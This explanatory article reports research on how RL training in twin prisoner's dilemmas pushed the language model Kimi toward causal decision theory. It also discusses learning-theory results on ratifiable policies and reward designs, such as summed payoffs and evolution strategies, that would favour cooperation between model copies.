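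Kimi's answers after training were inconsistent. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, it never said yes before training but said yes 18 times out of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users tend to favour cooperating in this game, recommends irrational behaviour in it, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to conclude that cooperation is rational.

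In a related benchmark question, Kimi was told of a survey in which LessWrong users strongly preferred taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. It chose CDT 12 percent of the time before training and 25 percent afterwards, but still usually chose EDT.

The researchers say the experiment shows that this effect is possible, not how large it would be in practice. They trained one model in a very simple setting, which they designed to bring out the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train their products on games that so closely resemble a twin prisoner's dilemma. More general training with several agents could create similar pressure. This pressure would probably be weaker and noisier, though it might act over far more training, and a company might easily override it with other training.

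More capable models have so far tended to move away from CDT. A developer of DTBench takes this as evidence that companies are not yet doing much of the kind of multi-agent training that would push models towards CDT.

### Might FDT also recommend defecting?

Two commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting in these games too. They did not explain why in detail, but several features of the games might lead FDT to recommend it.

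Two instances with the same weights may not run the same decision procedure, because Kimi could reason from dominance in one answer and from superrationality in another. Several prompts also included a warning that the other player might not make the same choice as the model.

The 10-point prompts also require an FDT agent to be more confident that the other instance runs the same procedure. Suppose an instance running some other procedure would cooperate half the time. If the agent chooses between cooperating for certain and defecting for certain, the probability of a shared procedure above which it should cooperate rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

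What the agent wants also matters. The payoffs in the prompts were points, but the training update used the difference between each answer's grade and the group average, and these differences always add up to zero. An agent that cared about this difference instead of the points would be in a zero-sum game, where copies cannot all gain by cooperating.

If FDT does recommend defecting, the training did not have to make Kimi favour CDT. One of the two commenters still found the shift unsurprising, because CDT gives a simpler argument for defecting and people generally associate it with defection in prisoner's dilemmas.

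### Policies that learning agents can settle on

Theorists had predicted the pressure towards defection several years earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learning agents whose rewards depend directly on their policies as well as their acts. In their example, self-driving cars that drive carefully on any one day may prevent accidents with little downside. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut the cars off more often, and the cars' journeys take longer.

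The agents in the paper are *value-based*. Each estimates how much reward every act brings, updates these estimates from experience, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every act the agent sometimes takes under the policy has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Ratifiability is a version of Jeffrey's test for decisions, applied to policies.

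In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows the agent's probability *p* of taking one box. Taking one box earns an average of 10*p*, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. At any *p*, the agent therefore finds that taking both boxes earns more, and always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. That policy earns 5, whereas always taking one box would earn 10.

When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is defection. Other games can have better ratifiable policies, but a learner may not reach them. For example, if players get 2 each when both choose A and 1 each when both choose B, always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so a learner may end up with either.

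Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits for it there. As soon as the agent favours one city, the other looks safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours its current best guess cannot do this, so it keeps switching between them. The prisoner's dilemma between copies has no such cycle, because defecting earns more at every value of *p*.

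The result also depends on exploration. If an agent stops trying other acts, the acts it still takes only have to be equally good, which is a weaker condition. Any policy that always takes the same act meets it, including one that always cooperates. The table's row with 16 cooperators is similar, since nothing changes as long as no answer defects.

Bell and colleagues left open whether their results extend to methods that adjust a policy directly, as Kimi's training did. The slope calculation covers such methods in the prisoner's dilemma. It gives the direction of the average update but, unlike their theorem, doesn't establish any general result about where learning must end.

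Learning does not always lead to CDT's choice. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents assign values to whole policies instead of acts, and learn to use the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that models how its environment depends on its policy. The researchers tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box holds $1 and a predictor of varying accuracy reads the agent's policy. The agent consistently found the best policy at each level of accuracy, but it had full information about the rewards, and Kimi's training method did not use such information in this way.

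### Training against varied opponents

Weis and colleagues at Google had more success in getting agents to cooperate without changing their selfish rewards. They trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, which cooperated with set probabilities that depended on what had happened in the previous round. The agents could only infer from the play which kind of opponent they faced.

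The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when the agents were told who their opponent was.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three stages, which they tested separately:

1. Facing many unknown strategies teaches an agent to work out its opponent's behaviour and adapt to it within a single game.
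2. An agent that adapts is open to *extortion*. Its opponent can respond to its moves in a way that makes cooperating its best option while keeping a larger share of the payoff. A new agent trained only against an adapting agent learned to do this.
3. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Further training strengthens the change until both cooperate.

An agent doesn't need to learn to adapt if it is trained only against other learners or is told which opponent it faces.

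This is a causal route to cooperation, because an agent's move in one round affects what its opponent does in the next. It would not have helped Kimi, whose games had only one round. Even if those games had included varied opponents, defecting would still have scored at least 1 point more than cooperating against each one. The networks that learned to cooperate in a one-shot game could respond to a difference signal, which Kimi did not have.

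### Rewards that would favour cooperation

The simplest change is to reward each answer with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it raises the sum by 1. In a symmetric game, a player's cooperation gives its copy as much as the copy's cooperation gives the player, so using the sum restores the missing +2.

The next table compares three ways of grading the group with 8 cooperators and 8 defectors, again with the 2-point temptation.

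| What the grade measures | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff against the other 15 answers | −1/15 | 16/15 | Defecting |
| Both players' payoffs against the other 15 answers | 22/15 | 8/15 | Cooperating |
| Own payoff against an identical answer | 1 | 0 | Cooperating |

In this group, training favours cooperation if the reward gives the other player's payoff more than about 55 percent of the weight it gives the player's own. With the 10-point temptation, rewarding the players' total payoff pushes the model towards cooperating 9/16 of the time, which is also the best policy for copies that make separate random choices.

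There is some evidence that this works for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports training agents based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. Agents trained with GRPO on the summed rewards cooperated, while those trained with GRPO on their own rewards exploited others where they could.

An agent that only maximises the players' total payoff would also cooperate with a program that always defects. The same researchers trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how opponents learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated almost fully with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected.

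In the third row of the table, developers fix the random sampling so that both copies always make the same choice. A cooperator then always earns 1 and a defector 0. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested this setup but acknowledged that developers do not normally train models this way.

Developers could also compare different versions of a model instead of different answers from one version. In a method called *evolution strategies*, they create many versions with slightly altered weights, test each one, and move the model towards those that score best. If each version plays only its own copies with the 2-point temptation, a version that cooperates 60 percent of the time averages 0.6 points and one that cooperates 50 percent of the time averages 0.5. This comparison favours cooperation because it includes the effect of changing *p* for both players.

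The Kimi researchers suggest another approach, which keeps the selfish reward but trains or tells the model to choose the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. If defecting alone earned 2 points, the model would always cooperate, leaving no defecting answers to reinforce. But if defecting alone earned 4, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75 percent of the time. The remaining answers would defect and earn higher grades, so training would again push the model towards defecting. Giving the model an outside source of random numbers might prevent this, since it would not have to randomise internally.

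Developers could instead tell the model to reason according to CDT during these games. The model might then associate the reasoning with the instruction and stop using it when the instruction was gone. The researchers warn that the instruction could also produce so much CDT reasoning that training would strengthen it in general.

Nobody has shown that rewarding cooperation would reverse the change in Kimi's views. One commenter expects it would, because the main alternatives to CDT that a model knows all support cooperating with a twin. Another thinks the model might just learn to do what its developer would want. A model rewarded for the total payoff could also cooperate for purely causal reasons, since its cooperation raises the total whatever its copy does.
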